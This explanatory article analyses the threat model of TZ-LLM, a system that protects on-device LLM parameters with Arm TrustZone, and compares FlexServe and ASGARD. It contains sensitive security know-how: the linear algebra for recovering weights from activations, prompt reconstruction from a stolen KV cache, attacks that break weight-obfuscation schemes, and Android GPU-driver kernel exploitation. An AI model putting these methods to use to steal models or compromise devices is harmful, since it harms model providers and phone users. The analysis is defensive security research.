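# The threat model for protecting on-device language models with Arm TrustZone

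## On-device language models and Arm TrustZone

An on-device language model is a large language model (LLM) that runs on a phone or another personal device instead of in its provider's data centre. The user's data can stay on the device, and an app does not have to wait for a network. But the provider must ship the model to people it has no particular reason to trust. The valuable part of a model is its parameters, the numbers that training produced, and anyone who copies them has the model. Some providers encrypt the model file, but the phone must decrypt the parameters to compute with them, and whoever controls the operating system can then read the decrypted copy in memory. A phone's owner can gain that control by jailbreaking the device, and a malicious app may gain it by exploiting a flaw in the system.

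Arm TrustZone is a security feature of Arm processors, common on phones, that creates a second, much smaller software environment whose memory the ordinary operating system cannot read. Device makers have mostly used it for light work such as managing keys. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a whole language model in this environment, and presents it as the first attempt to protect on-device LLMs with TrustZone.

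### The four parts of a threat model

Whether such a system is secure depends on which attacks its designers meant to stop, which they state in a threat model. The threat model identifies the assets to protect and describes who wants them and what that attacker can already do, such as install an app or rewrite the operating system. It also lists the components that the designers assume work correctly, together called the trusted computing base (TCB), and the attacks that they do not claim to stop. A system can do everything its threat model claims and still fail to protect an asset if the attacker uses an excluded method or finds a flaw in a trusted component.

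TZ-LLM aims mainly to protect the model's parameters, along with intermediate results that could help someone steal them. The attacker may control the ordinary operating system and everything that runs on it. Wang and colleagues describe three ways the attacker may try to get the model. The first is "directly accessing memory/flash". The second is using peripheral devices to "initiate malicious DMA requests", where DMA is a device's own access to memory. The third is an Iago attack, in which the untrusted operating system returns crafted results to trusted code that relies on it for a service, causing that code to leak the parameters. The design relies on the hardware and a small set of secure software to defend against these attacks.

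The threat model excludes physical attacks on memory confidentiality because TrustZone does not encrypt memory. It also excludes attacks on the cryptography and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from by-products of a computation such as its timing, because the paper treats both as "orthogonal to our concern". Finally, it excludes denial-of-service attacks, which stop the model from running, because "they do not compromise model confidentiality".

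### How TrustZone divides a device

TrustZone splits a device into two environments. The Rich Execution Environment (REE) holds the ordinary operating system, such as Linux, and the user's apps. The Trusted Execution Environment (TEE) holds its own minimal operating system and a few trusted applications (TAs). In TZ-LLM, one of these, the LLM TA, runs the model. *Learn the architecture* (2020), Arm's guide to TrustZone, explains that the two are separated because REE software is so large and complex that many openings remain despite efforts to secure it, while a small body of code leaves fewer.

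Both environments run on the same processor cores. At any moment a core is in either the secure or the non-secure state, and it can switch between them only through EL3, the highest of Arm's four privilege levels (apps run at EL0, operating systems at EL1 and hypervisors at EL2). The program at EL3 is the Secure Monitor. When the REE's kernel needs something from the TEE, it executes the Secure Monitor Call instruction (*smc*), which moves the core into the monitor. The monitor saves the REE's register contents, loads the TEE's, changes the bit that records the security state and passes control to the TEE. It has to save the register contents in software because the two states share most registers.

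TrustZone enforces memory protection outside the processor core. Each memory access carries a mark, in effect an extra address bit, that identifies it as secure or non-secure. A core in the non-secure state can issue only non-secure accesses, whatever its operating system writes into its page tables. The TrustZone Address Space Controller (TZASC) sits in front of main memory, checks each access's mark, and blocks non-secure accesses to regions that secure software has designated as secure memory. Only secure software can change the TZASC's settings.

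A TZASC region is one contiguous range of physical memory, and a controller has very few of them. Wang and colleagues count eight, whereas Arm gives nine for its TZC-400 controller. Microchip's *Region Access Filtering*, a manual page on a controller with nine regions, suggests why the counts differ. Region 0 is a default that covers any memory the other regions don't, and the other eight are fully programmable.

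TrustZone must also protect devices. A driver controls a device through memory-mapped I/O (MMIO), reading and writing the device's control registers at certain memory addresses. The TrustZone Protection Controller (TZPC) prevents non-secure cores from accessing the control registers of any device that secure software has marked as secure. The TZASC controls which devices can access secure memory. The interrupt controller routes secure devices' interrupts, the signals a device sends when, for instance, it finishes a job, to the TEE's operating system. Secure software can change the routing while the system runs, so one device can alternate between serving the TEE and the REE.

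### DMA, the SMMU and stage-2 page tables

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read or write memory without the CPU copying the data. The driver writes addresses to the device's control registers, and the device then makes the transfer. The page tables that limit which memory programs on the CPU can access do not apply to these transfers.

According to Arm's SMMU guide, *Learn the Architecture* (2023), the System Memory Management Unit (SMMU) translates the addresses in a device's DMA requests before they reach the rest of the system, and it can block the device from accessing particular regions. Each device can have its own translation tables, so the protection depends on software writing those tables correctly.

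A hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, controls the stage-2 page table. The operating system's tables translate a program's addresses into intermediate addresses, and the stage-2 table translates those into physical addresses. If the hypervisor leaves a page out of the stage-2 table, the operating system cannot reach it. A page can be as small as 4 KB.

*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) hides a model another way, using stage-2 tables to keep individual pages from the REE's operating system and SMMU tables to keep them from devices. The protected memory therefore doesn't have to be contiguous. FlexServe and TZ-LLM make a good comparison of designs, but they don't come from independent groups. Both were developed at the same institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Jinyu Gu and Zhichao Hua worked on both.

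### One inference in TZ-LLM

The largest model that Wang and colleagues tested was Llama-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. They stored each parameter in one byte, so together the parameters take up 7.9 GB. They ran their tests on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a development board with a Rockchip RK3588 processor and 16 GB of memory. The RK3588 includes a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator that handles the model's matrix multiplications.

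An inference begins when a client application in the REE calls the LLM TA through a Linux driver, and an *smc* transfers the call into the TEE. The LLM TA then restores a saved copy of its working state from flash storage instead of building it from scratch. In this copy, the inference software and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes, are already set up.

Next, the LLM TA needs memory for the parameters. All the free memory belongs to Linux, so the TEE's operating system requests some from the driver in the REE. Linux returns the address of a block next to those it handed over before, and the TEE's operating system checks that the blocks are adjacent. The new block is not yet secure memory, so any program with control of the REE can still read it.

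This is deliberate, because the parameters have to come in through the REE. Linux manages the file system that holds the model file, so the LLM TA passes its read requests to the client application, and the REE's file system puts the encrypted parameters directly into the new block. If the block were already closed, the REE would have to load the data into another buffer, and the TEE would then have to copy it across. The REE handles ciphertext here and does not have the key.

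The TEE's operating system then extends the end of the TZASC region to cover the new block and makes the block available to the LLM TA. The LLM TA decrypts the parameters only after the block is protected, because decrypting them earlier would briefly leave the plaintext parameters in memory that the REE can read.

The system performs these steps in stages, allocating, reading, protecting and decrypting memory for later layers while the LLM TA computes with the early ones. This is possible because each layer's operations use only that layer's parameters, and the order of operations is fixed in advance, so the LLM TA can always determine which parameters it will need next. The secure region grows from one end as the computation advances.

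The first phase, called prefill, processes all the tokens of the prompt. The CPU does some of the operations, including self-attention, and the NPU does the matrix multiplications. The LLM TA issues these multiplications as secure NPU jobs, whose commands and data are in secure memory. For each job, a small driver in the TEE places an empty placeholder job in the REE NPU driver's queue. When the placeholder reaches the front, the REE driver hands over the NPU. The TEE driver then blocks the REE's access to the NPU's control registers, takes over the NPU's interrupts, gives the NPU access to the secure memory that the job uses, and starts the real job. When the job ends, control of the NPU returns to the REE.

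The model then produces its answer one token at a time, in a phase called decoding. It stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, so the cache grows with each new token. The KV cache and the activations, which are the intermediate values of the computation, occupy a second secure region. Both are small compared with the parameters. For a prompt of 512 tokens, Wang and colleagues measured 64 MB for the KV cache and about 267 MB for the activations. The client application receives the finished text.

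After answering a request, the LLM TA immediately frees the KV cache and the activations. It releases the parameters more slowly, as the REE runs short of memory, starting with the last layers so that the secure region shrinks from the same end from which it grew. The TEE's operating system wipes each block before returning it to Linux. Parameters of the early layers may stay decrypted in memory so that the next request can start without waiting, so the TZASC has to protect them between requests as well.

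### Why the TEE needs the REE for memory and the NPU

A TEE depends partly on the REE. Arm notes that a TEE typically runs only when the REE's scheduler gives it time, and that OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TEEs, uses a helper program in the REE for services such as storage. TZ-LLM likewise relies on the REE for its model file and for scheduling its CPU threads. Design choices made for performance make it depend on the REE in two more ways.

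Traditional TEEs provide secure memory in the simplest way, by reserving it when the device starts. A service that handles keys needs little memory, but Llama-3-8B needs 8.4 GB in all, more than half the memory of the test board. According to Wang and colleagues, even the best-equipped phones on the market have no more than 24 GB. A permanent reservation of that size would keep memory from other apps all day, even though the model runs only occasionally. The secure memory therefore has to grow when a request arrives and shrink afterwards, and only the REE can supply the extra memory.

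The TZASC makes this difficult because its eight regions cannot cover free memory page by page. On a running system, free memory is scattered in small pages, and 7.9 GB amounts to about two million pages of 4 KB. TZ-LLM therefore uses Linux's Contiguous Memory Allocator, which reserves a long stretch of memory at startup but lets Linux use it for movable data. When the TEE needs the space, Linux copies that data elsewhere. Newer hardware could ease the constraint. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2021), a guide to the Realm Management Extension, describes processors that move memory dynamically into a protected address space, but Wang and colleagues found no such confidential-computing hardware on mobile devices when they wrote.

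On the test board's CPU alone, prefill of a 512-token prompt took 164 seconds, all before the first word of an answer. That is too slow for an assistant, so the TEE needs the NPU. The TEE cannot keep the NPU permanently, because apps in the REE use it to recognise objects, read text in images and improve photographs.

TZ-LLM shares the NPU between the REE and the TEE without putting a complete driver in each. It estimates that the Rockchip driver, with the parts of Linux it depends on, has more than 60,000 lines of code, all of which would have to be trusted if moved into the TEE. The basic functions of the TEE's own operating system take 17,000. TZ-LLM therefore moves only about 1,000 lines into the TEE, enough to set up a job, start it and detect when it has finished. Power management and the job queue stay in the REE. As a result, an attacker who controls the REE controls when each secure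 NPU job runs, and the TEE driver has to check every job before starting it.

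## What the attacker is after: parameters, activations and the KV cache

TZ-LLM keeps the parameters, the activations and the KV cache in secure memory, but they differ in value to a thief. Someone who copies the parameters can run the model on any machine, as often as they like, and train it further for other purposes, and the provider cannot take the copy back. Wang et al. and Wu et al. both note that such a model can cost millions of dollars to develop.

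A company may fine-tune a public model, which means training it further on the company's own data. Anyone can download the public model, so the company's secret is only the difference between the public parameters and the fine-tuned ones. That difference is usually small, which helps an attacker who has seen only a disguised copy of the private model.

TZ-LLM protects the activations and the KV cache because they may help someone steal the model. FlexServe also aims to keep the user's input and output confidential, which is another reason to protect this data, since it carries traces of the prompt.

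### Solving for the parameters

Wang and colleagues do not explain how activations would help a thief, but the algebra is short. Most of a language model's parameters are in its linear layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights:

Y = XW

Here W holds the layer's parameters, and X and Y are activations: X is the layer's input, with one row for each token, and Y is its output. In Llama-3-8B the input to most of these layers is 4,096 numbers wide, so each column of W has 4,096 unknowns. Every token whose input and output the attacker sees gives one linear equation for each column. Once the attacker has 4,096 tokens with linearly independent inputs, X is square and invertible, so the attacker can compute W = X⁻¹Y.

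With fewer tokens, many different matrices fit the same data, because adding any matrix N for which XN = 0 to W leaves the outputs unchanged. A 512-token prompt supplies at most 512 equations per column, so the attacker needs at least eight such prompts. They would probably need more, because similar text produces similar rows and computers round the results. They could collect extra rows and look for the W that fits them best.

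An attacker who controls the phone can send the model as many prompts as they like, so 4,096 is not much of an obstacle. W stays secret because the attacker never sees X and Y together. In TZ-LLM, both are in the input and output buffers of the secure NPU jobs. If a system kept the weights in secure memory but left those buffers open, the attacker could still recover the weights.

Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, mostly helps an attacker who is trying to recover the parameters. With one byte per parameter, as in Wang and colleagues' tests, each parameter is one of only 256 values multiplied by a scale it shares with its neighbours. An attacker who has worked out the scales can round an approximate solution to the nearest permitted value and get the stored parameter exactly. FlexServe's NPU multiplies 8-bit integers, which introduces no rounding error, so an attacker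 who sees the outputs before the system reduces them to fewer bits has exact results to work from.

The minimum of 4,096 applies to solving linear equations when the weights can be any real numbers. If quantisation limits each weight to 256 possible values, fewer equations could in principle single out one matrix. But the attacker would have to search through combinations of values, which is a much harder computation than inverting a matrix.

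### What the KV cache contains

The KV cache holds the outputs of two linear layers in each block of the model. The values are V = XW_v. The keys are XW_k with a rotation applied to encode each token's position, and anyone who knows the model's design can undo the rotation. An attacker who steals the cache therefore has the outputs Y of these two layers, but not their input X.

That isn't enough to find the weights. Take any invertible matrix M. Then

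(XM)(M⁻¹W_v) = XW_v

so the inputs XM and the weights M⁻¹W_v would have produced exactly the same cache as the real ones. More prompts don't remove this ambiguity, because the same M works for all of them. And even a complete solution would yield only a small part of the model. In Llama-3-8B, W_k and W_v each turn 4,096 numbers into 1,024. Over 32 layers they contain about 268 million parameters, roughly 3% of the total.

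The argument fails where the attacker can work out X some other way. In the first layer, X depends only on the tokens and on the embedding table, which assigns a vector to each token. The attacker knows their own prompt, and if the provider fine-tuned a public model, the public table may be close to the private one. The cache would then let the attacker approximate that layer's two matrices. In later layers, X depends on all the parameters before it, so an estimate of X from the public model would be less reliable.

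The cache is much more revealing about the prompt. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each with eight key-value heads of size 128. For each token it stores

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers,

where the 2 stands for keys and values. At 16 bits each, that is 128 KiB per token and 64 MiB for a 512-token prompt, which agrees with the 64 MB that Wang and colleagues measured. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes 17 bits of information. The cache stores about a million bits for each token, so there is ample room for it to identify the text.

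### Recovering prompts from a stolen cache

In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker can reconstruct users' inputs from the KV cache. They focused on cloud services, where providers often keep the cache outside the protected environment because it is so large. They assumed the attacker has the cache and either the model's weights or those of the public model it was derived from. They tested the attack on 1,000 real conversations, using seven models with one to eight billion parameters, and scored the results mainly with BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning on which identical texts score 1.

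The simplest attack inverts the known weight matrices to solve for X. It recovered the prompts perfectly from the first layer of LLaMA-7B, whose key and value matrices are square. It scored 0.071 on LLaMA-3.1-8B, because that model's matrices reduce 4,096 numbers to 1,024 and have no inverse. It failed in the later layers of every model, because X there mixes information from many tokens.

A second attack works without inversion. The attacker guesses the next token, runs the guess through their own copy of the model and compares the resulting cache entry with the stolen one. The right token gives a much closer match than the others. The attacker needs only one layer's cache, which is 4 KiB per token for Llama-3-8B. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, trying only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary kept 96.1% of the accuracy and cut the average time per layer from 5.06 to 2.17 seconds.

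How well the attack works depends on which weights the attacker has. The table gives BERTScores for a version of the attack in which the attacker has also studied how cache entries behave for known inputs.

| Stolen cache | Attacker's weights | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | The same model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| A fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B | The public LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.894 | 0.258 | 0.762 |
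| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-7B | 0.075 | 0.062 | 0.060 |

Luo and colleagues also loaded the whole stolen cache into a model and asked the model to repeat what came before. This recovered the gist more often than the wording, with an average score of 0.58.

All three attacks need the model or a closely related one. An attacker who steals only the cache therefore cannot run them if TZ-LLM keeps the model's parameters secret and no public model resembles that model, but probably can if the provider fine-tuned a public model.

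*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) cites LeftoverLocals, an attack on real hardware that reconstructed a language model's responses from data left in a GPU's local memory. Activations can expose training data as well as prompts. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes BiSR, an attack on split learning, where two parties train a model together by exchanging activations. BiSR reconstructed private fine-tuning data from what they exchanged.

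On a phone, though, protecting the cache does less for the user's privacy than these results suggest. If an ordinary app sends the prompt, an attacker who controls the operating system can read it in the app before it reaches the model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. FlexServe can keep both the prompt and the answer secret only when the client is a trusted application in the TEE.

Protecting the KV cache does help keep earlier conversations private. FlexServe keeps caches from past requests for reuse, and encrypts them before writing them to storage when Linux needs the memory. Without that protection, an attacker who took over the operating system could read what the user had asked before the attack. TZ-LLM frees the KV cache after each answer, which leaves little of the user's history for an attacker to read.

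### Is it enough to hide part of the model?

Before TZ-LLM, many researchers tried to avoid running a whole model inside a TEE, because a TEE with only a CPU is slow. One approach is to protect only some layers. Another, called TEE-shielded LLM partition, involves disguising the weights and then sending the heavy matrix multiplications to an untrusted accelerator. If the disguise were good enough, the TEE would not need gigabytes of secure memory or control of the NPU.

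*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) describes the general method. The TEE turns W into a disguised matrix W′ and sends it to the accelerator, which computes XW′. The TEE then corrects this result to obtain XW. Because the accelerator can see X, XW has to stay in the TEE. Otherwise the attacker could solve for W as above, however W is disguised.

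It is hard to correct the result without a lot of computation. The TEE could hide W very well by adding a matrix R of random numbers to it, but correcting the result would then require computing XR, which is as much work as computing XW. Practical schemes therefore use simpler ways to hide W. Zhou and colleagues found that seven published schemes were all built from four operations, and that each operation leaves something visible.

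| What the TEE does to W | How it corrects the result | What the accelerator can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles the columns | Puts the output columns back in order | Every column, intact |
| Multiplies each column by a secret number | Divides each output column by that number | The direction of every column |
| Adds secret numbers to a few entries | Subtracts their contribution | Nearly all the entries unchanged |
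| Adds a low-rank mask, a matrix built from a few secret vectors | Subtracts the mask's contribution, which is cheap to compute | Each column's components outside the few dimensions that the mask covers |

A column of 4,096 numbers is a vector in 4,096 dimensions, with a length and a direction. Fine-tuning changes the parameters so little that a column of the private model points in almost the same direction as the matching column of the public model.

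Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used this in ArrowMatch, an attack they describe in *Game of Arrows*. It compares the directions of the disguised columns with those in the public model to identify each column, even after shuffling and scaling. They tested it on four language models, seven datasets and five disguises. The stolen models were about as accurate as if there had been no protection, and the attack recovered the private weights with over 98% accuracy.

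*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) reports another attack, which combines prior knowledge with a statistical weakness in the earlier schemes. Its defense, also called LoRO, adds a mask that changes every entry of W. To limit the overhead of the correction, LoRO builds the mask from low-rank factors and reuses a few of them across all layers, which cuts the secure memory needed from gigabytes to tens of megabytes. On the paper's relative measure of a stolen model's accuracy, LoRO scored 0.94 and the earlier schemes at least 3.37. Inference took 1.49 times as long on average with LoRO, compared with 112 times as long when everything ran in the TEE.

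*Game of Arrows* also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the columns' directions by adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each. About a year later, in August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) showed that because every column contains the same vector, an attacker can estimate it from the disguised matrix, remove it and compare directions as before. The attack correctly matched 99.92% to 100% of the columns. The rebuilt classification models gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs.

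ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem cryptographers believe to be intractable. Liu and colleagues point out that this argument is backwards. Proving that the scheme is hard to break requires showing that anyone who could break it could also solve Learning with Errors, but the designers only rewrote their scheme so that it looked like that problem.

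When Liu and colleagues increased the number of vectors used to build the masks from 64 to 512, agreement between the stolen model and the original fell from 95.53% to 48.05%. But more vectors also mean more work for the TEE, which the scheme was meant to avoid.

In September 2026 Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, an attack that also applies to LoRO. Schemes like LoRO change their masks from time to time to limit how much data the attacker can gather about any one mask. But each change gives the attacker another disguised copy of the same weights. Collapse compares several copies to find the few dimensions that the masks occupy, and removes the masks. In a layer of width 768, for example, a mask of rank two leaves 766 dimensions of every column untouched. The attack then uses the public model and a small amount of data to restore the order and lengths of the columns. Zhou and colleagues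 propose stronger disguises that mix the columns, but they tested these only against the existing version of Collapse and do not claim that the disguises are secure in general.

Wang, Guan and colleagues presented another scheme, *SLIM*, at ICML 2026. It too mixes the weight vectors with one another, using block-diagonal matrices of reflections and repeated shuffling. Disguised data can pass through several layers before returning to the TEE, which makes SLIM up to 13.80 times as fast as earlier schemes. Mixing removes the feature that ArrowMatch and Collapse rely on, so neither attack, as published, would obviously work on SLIM. But SLIM is not among the seven schemes that Zhou and colleagues analysed, and the evidence for its security comes from its designers, as it did for ArrowCloak and LoRO when they appeared.

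The attacks depend on a public model close to the private one, so a provider that trained its model from scratch and published nothing would not be exposed to them in this form. Many of the models in the 2026 experiments were much smaller than Llama-3-8B, and Zhou and colleagues' largest had 1.5 billion parameters. But the attacks use ordinary linear algebra on one matrix at a time, and nothing in them suggests that larger models would be safe.

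This history supports TZ-LLM's decision to keep all the parameters inside the TEE. Speed is the usual objection to doing so. Xiong and colleagues give a 112-fold slowdown, but that is for a TEE without an accelerator, and the slowdown is much smaller once the TEE can use the NPU. On three sets of realistic prompts, TZ-LLM took on average between 5.2% and 28.3% longer to produce its first token than an unprotected system that also loaded its parameters from flash storage. It generated later tokens 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. These figures show that full protection need not be as slow as was assumed in the partitioned designs, though they don't show that TZ-LLM is faster than LoRO, because they come from different hardware and a different baseline.

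### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also copy a model without seeing any of its internal data, by sending it many prompts, collecting the answers and training another model to imitate them. Isolation cannot prevent this, because the answers have to leave the TEE to be of any use. Neither TZ-LLM nor FlexServe mentions this attack in its threat model.

The imitation has its own parameters rather than the original's, and it may do badly on kinds of question that the prompts did not cover. Training it also takes data and computing power, whereas copying the parameters takes neither. Researchers therefore use imitation as a baseline when they test disguises. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the stolen model's accuracy is no more than five percentage points below the original's, and they compare the results with those of an attacker who has only the answers.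 On average, their stronger disguises brought Collapse down to that attacker's level.

An attacker can also combine the two kinds of theft. ArrowMatch and Collapse both use the model's answers to determine what the disguised weights leave uncertain, mainly the column lengths. Collapse needs labelled data no more than 1% the size of the original training set. Liu and colleagues' attack on ArrowCloak does not need the model's answers.

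The form of the answers determines how much they reveal. TZ-LLM returns text. If it returned a score for every token in the vocabulary, the attacker would see the raw output of the model's last linear layer. As with the KV cache, they would know Y but not X, and could determine that layer's weights up to an unknown matrix M.

A provider that runs its model in a data centre can count each customer's requests and block anyone who sends suspiciously many. Requests to an on-device model never reach the provider. The LLM TA could keep a count inside the TEE and refuse to answer beyond some limit, but the limit would also apply to honest users, and an attacker could get round it by using several phones.

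## Who the attacker is and which components are trusted

The attacker in TZ-LLM's threat model controls the REE's kernel, the core of its operating system. This attacker may be either a curious phone owner or a malicious app.

The owner has the easier job because they have the phone in hand for as long as they like, can put off installing security updates, and on some models can unlock the bootloader and boot a modified version of Linux. They can also choose which phone to attack, so if a provider ships the same parameters to every customer, the theft has to succeed only once, on the supported phone with the weakest defences. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes another system for protecting on-device models from the same attacker, whom Moon and colleagues call a malicious device owner in the slides for their talk.

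Android gives a malicious app few privileges, so the app has to exploit a flaw to reach the kernel. An attacker who only wants the model's parameters has little reason to do this on someone else's phone when they can buy their own. The app is a greater danger to the user's prompts than an attacker working on their own phone.

With control of the kernel, either attacker can read and change all memory outside the TEE, reprogram any device assigned to the REE, decide when the TEE's threads run, and answer the TEE's requests however they like. Kernel control doesn't let them run code in the secure state, so they can't access secure memory unless a trusted component fails.

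### How apps take over the Android kernel

Wu and colleagues justify the same assumption by noting that Linux has 40 million lines of code and 9,756 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. These figures overstate the problem somewhat because much of Linux supports hardware that no phone contains, so evidence about actual exploits is more useful.

According to Google's December 2025 post *Further Hardening Android GPUs*, most exploits of Android kernel drivers since 2021 have targeted the graphics processor (GPU). Apps need the GPU to draw on the screen, so Android has to let them send requests to the GPU driver, which runs with full kernel privileges. A flaw in how the driver handles a request can let an app corrupt the kernel's memory. The problem affects more than one manufacturer. In their conference talk *Skin in the game*, fish and Ling demonstrated full control of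 several Android devices through flaws in GPU memory management, and covered the Adreno, Mali and PowerVR GPU families.

*PhantomMap*, a paper by Hu, Tang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, shows that an ordinary Android user without special privileges who knows of one memory-corruption bug in the kernel can use the driver for Arm's Mali GPUs to gain access to the kernel's own memory. On its own, such a bug may only let the attacker damage a small piece of kernel data. But when an app asks for GPU memory, the driver records which physical pages it has set aside and maps them into the app's address space only later, in response to a separate request. It doesn't check the pages before mapping them, so if the attacker has corrupted the record in the meantime, the driver gives the app access to kernel memory.

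Hu and colleagues built 15 working exploits from 13 known vulnerabilities, including one with no previously published exploit. Vendors have since patched all 13. Hu and colleagues also wrote a driver change that blocks the technique itself and reduces performance by an average of 0.56% on a Pixel 6 and 0.34% on a Pixel 7.

Google and Arm have taken a broader approach for the Mali driver, which about 45% of Android devices use. They divided the requests that the driver accepts into three groups. Apps can still send the requests they need for normal operation, but Android limits profiling requests to developers' tools and blocks obsolete and debugging requests. This prevents apps from reaching many flaws in the driver, including undiscovered ones. Attacks are therefore harder for a malicious app, although the first group of requests has to stay open. The restrictions do little against a determined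 owner, because a rooted phone already gives its owner full control and lets developers opt out.

All this supports Wang and colleagues' assumption that the attacker controls the kernel. None of these exploits alone gives access to TZ-LLM's secure memory. Even if an attacker can make the GPU request any physical address, the TZASC, as TZ-LLM configures it, rejects the GPU's requests for the model's memory.

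### What TZ-LLM trusts

TZ-LLM's TCB contains the TEE's operating system, the small NPU driver in the TEE, the LLM TA, the Secure Monitor at EL3, and the TrustZone and NPU hardware. Wang and colleagues trust nothing in the REE, so Linux, the full NPU driver, all apps and all non-secure devices may be hostile. They also don't trust the rest of the TEE, where the attacker may control other TAs and other secure devices.

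Wang and colleagues rely on secure boot to guarantee the integrity of the trusted components. As the phone starts, each program checks the vendor's signature on the next one before running it, beginning with code built into the chip. An attacker therefore cannot replace the TEE's operating system with their own version. However, the signed code may still contain bugs that an attacker can exploit once the phone is running. Secure boot helps protect the NPU only if the checks include any firmware that the NPU runs.

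Distrusting other TAs makes sense because each one that accepts requests from the REE gives an attacker another possible way in. In TZ-LLM, the TEE's operating system gives every TA its own address space and lets only the LLM TA use the key that decrypts the model. It also sets the TZASC to block other secure devices from accessing the parameters. An attacker who takes over another TA therefore still has to break the TEE's operating system or the LLM TA itself to reach the model.

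The LLM TA is probably the largest of the trusted programs. Wang and colleagues built it from llama.cpp, an open-source inference program, and OpenSSL, a library of cryptographic functions. Each of these projects is much larger than the TEE's 17,000-line operating system, though the LLM TA may need only part of their code. The LLM TA also has to process prompts that the attacker has written. An attacker who gained control of it through a flaw in this code would have access to the decrypted parameters without breaking anything else.

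### How FlexServe and ASGARD draw the boundary

FlexServe trusts every component in the secure world. Its threat model therefore excludes an attacker who takes over an unrelated TA and uses it to steal the model, an attack that TZ-LLM claims to withstand. FlexServe also adds a trusted program, the Flex-Monitor, which runs at EL2 and EL3 and manages the page tables that hide the model.

Wu and colleagues also assume that the kernel is genuine when the phone starts and that the attacker takes it over only afterwards. They probably assume this because FlexServe reuses the kernel's own NPU driver for secure work, after isolating it from the rest of Linux, so the driver's code has to be genuine to begin with. An owner who unlocks the bootloader and starts the phone with an altered kernel would break this assumption. TZ-LLM does not trust the kernel even at startup.

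ASGARD, by Moon and colleagues, runs the model in a protected virtual machine instead of a TA. The virtual machine has its own copy of Linux, and a small hypervisor hides its memory from the phone's main operating system. Moon and colleagues extended pKVM, a hypervisor for Android, and tested the result on the RK3588S, which is closely related to TZ-LLM's processor. Because the virtual machine runs ordinary Linux, it can use Rockchip's NPU driver unmodified. The manufacturer doesn't have to change its Secure Monitor either.

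This convenience makes the TCB larger. The hypervisor remains small, since Moon and colleagues added about 2,000 lines to its original 12,000 to control the NPU's access to memory. But the virtual machine's software is also trusted, and it took up 17.4 MB even after they switched off 471 of the 915 options in its Linux kernel. For comparison, they cite 1.50 MB for the TEE operating system on a Google Pixel XL and 0.21 MB for the one on a Samsung Galaxy S7. ASGARD's TCB must also include the TEE operating system, because secure software on these processors can read all of the normal world's memory, including the virtual machine's.

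| | TZ-LLM | FlexServe | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | A TA | The secure world | A protected virtual machine in the normal world |
| Trusted system software | TEE operating system, TEE NPU driver, EL3 monitor | All secure-world software, Flex-Monitor at EL2 and EL3 | Hypervisor at EL2, EL3 monitor, all secure-world software, the virtual machine's Linux |
| Other TAs | Untrusted | Trusted | Trusted |
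| The phone's main kernel | Untrusted throughout | Genuine at startup, untrusted later | Verified at startup, untrusted later |

ASGARD's protection also requires an SMMU in front of every device that can access memory. Hu and colleagues report that most production devices do not enable the SMMU for the Mali GPU by default, because the GPU translates addresses itself. A manufacturer would have to enable it for ASGARD's guarantee to hold on such a phone.

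Leaving the NPU's interrupts to the phone's main kernel creates another weakness. An attacker who controls that kernel could falsely signal to the virtual machine that an NPU job had finished, causing the next operation to start with incomplete data. Moon and colleagues note that, with the right data, an operation could pass its raw weights to the next one. They consider it difficult to extract a whole model this way, because networks have many layers and some layers discard information. TZ-LLM prevents this attack by sending the NPU's interrupts directly to the TEE during secure jobs.

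ASGARD's overhead was small in tests, at 2.01% for MobileNetV1, an image classifier. But each virtual machine had only 512 MB of memory and the tests used small image and text networks, so the results don't show how ASGARD would perform with an 8 GB language model.

### How far to trust the TEE's operating system

An attacker who took over the TEE's operating system would immediately have access to the model, because that operating system decrypts the model key, controls the page tables that separate the TAs, and configures which memory the TZASC protects. Researchers have found exploitable flaws in commercial TEE operating systems, so small size alone is not a good reason to treat this one as safe.

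Wang and colleagues tried not to weaken the existing system. They changed 112 lines of its code, less than 1% of the total. Of these, 62 map the memory that Linux hands over, and 50 change the settings of the TZASC and the TZPC while the phone is running. The changes are small because the secure region grows and shrinks only at one end. If the LLM TA could release memory from the middle, the operating system would need extra code to close the gaps.

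A reviewer can read the 112 lines of code in an afternoon, but they help determine which memory Linux can read. A mistake in them could expose the parameters even if the attacker never breaks into the TEE.

Wang and colleagues also run the TEE's NPU driver in user mode, with the limited privileges of an application. If the driver ran inside the TEE's operating system, an attacker who exploited a bug in it could control the whole TEE. In user mode, the driver can reach the NPU's control registers but not those of other secure devices. The operating system also allows the NPU to access only the memory regions that hold the parameters, the intermediate results, the job's commands and the NPU's own page tables. Otherwise, the driver could use the NPU to read memory that the driver cannot read directly.

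This mostly protects the phone's other secrets. An attacker who took over the driver could not use it to read another TA's keys, but could use it to reach the model's parameters, because the NPU has to read them to do its work. Wang and colleagues count the driver's 1,000 lines among their additions to llama.cpp, which suggests that in their prototype the driver is part of the same program that holds the parameters. According to their security analysis, a compromised LLM TA also could not access the memory of other TAs or the operating system, but the attacker would already have the model.

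Still, this containment matters to a phone maker that already keeps its customers' keys in the TEE. The maker has good reason to refuse a large new program there, but will find it easier to accept one that cannot endanger the keys.

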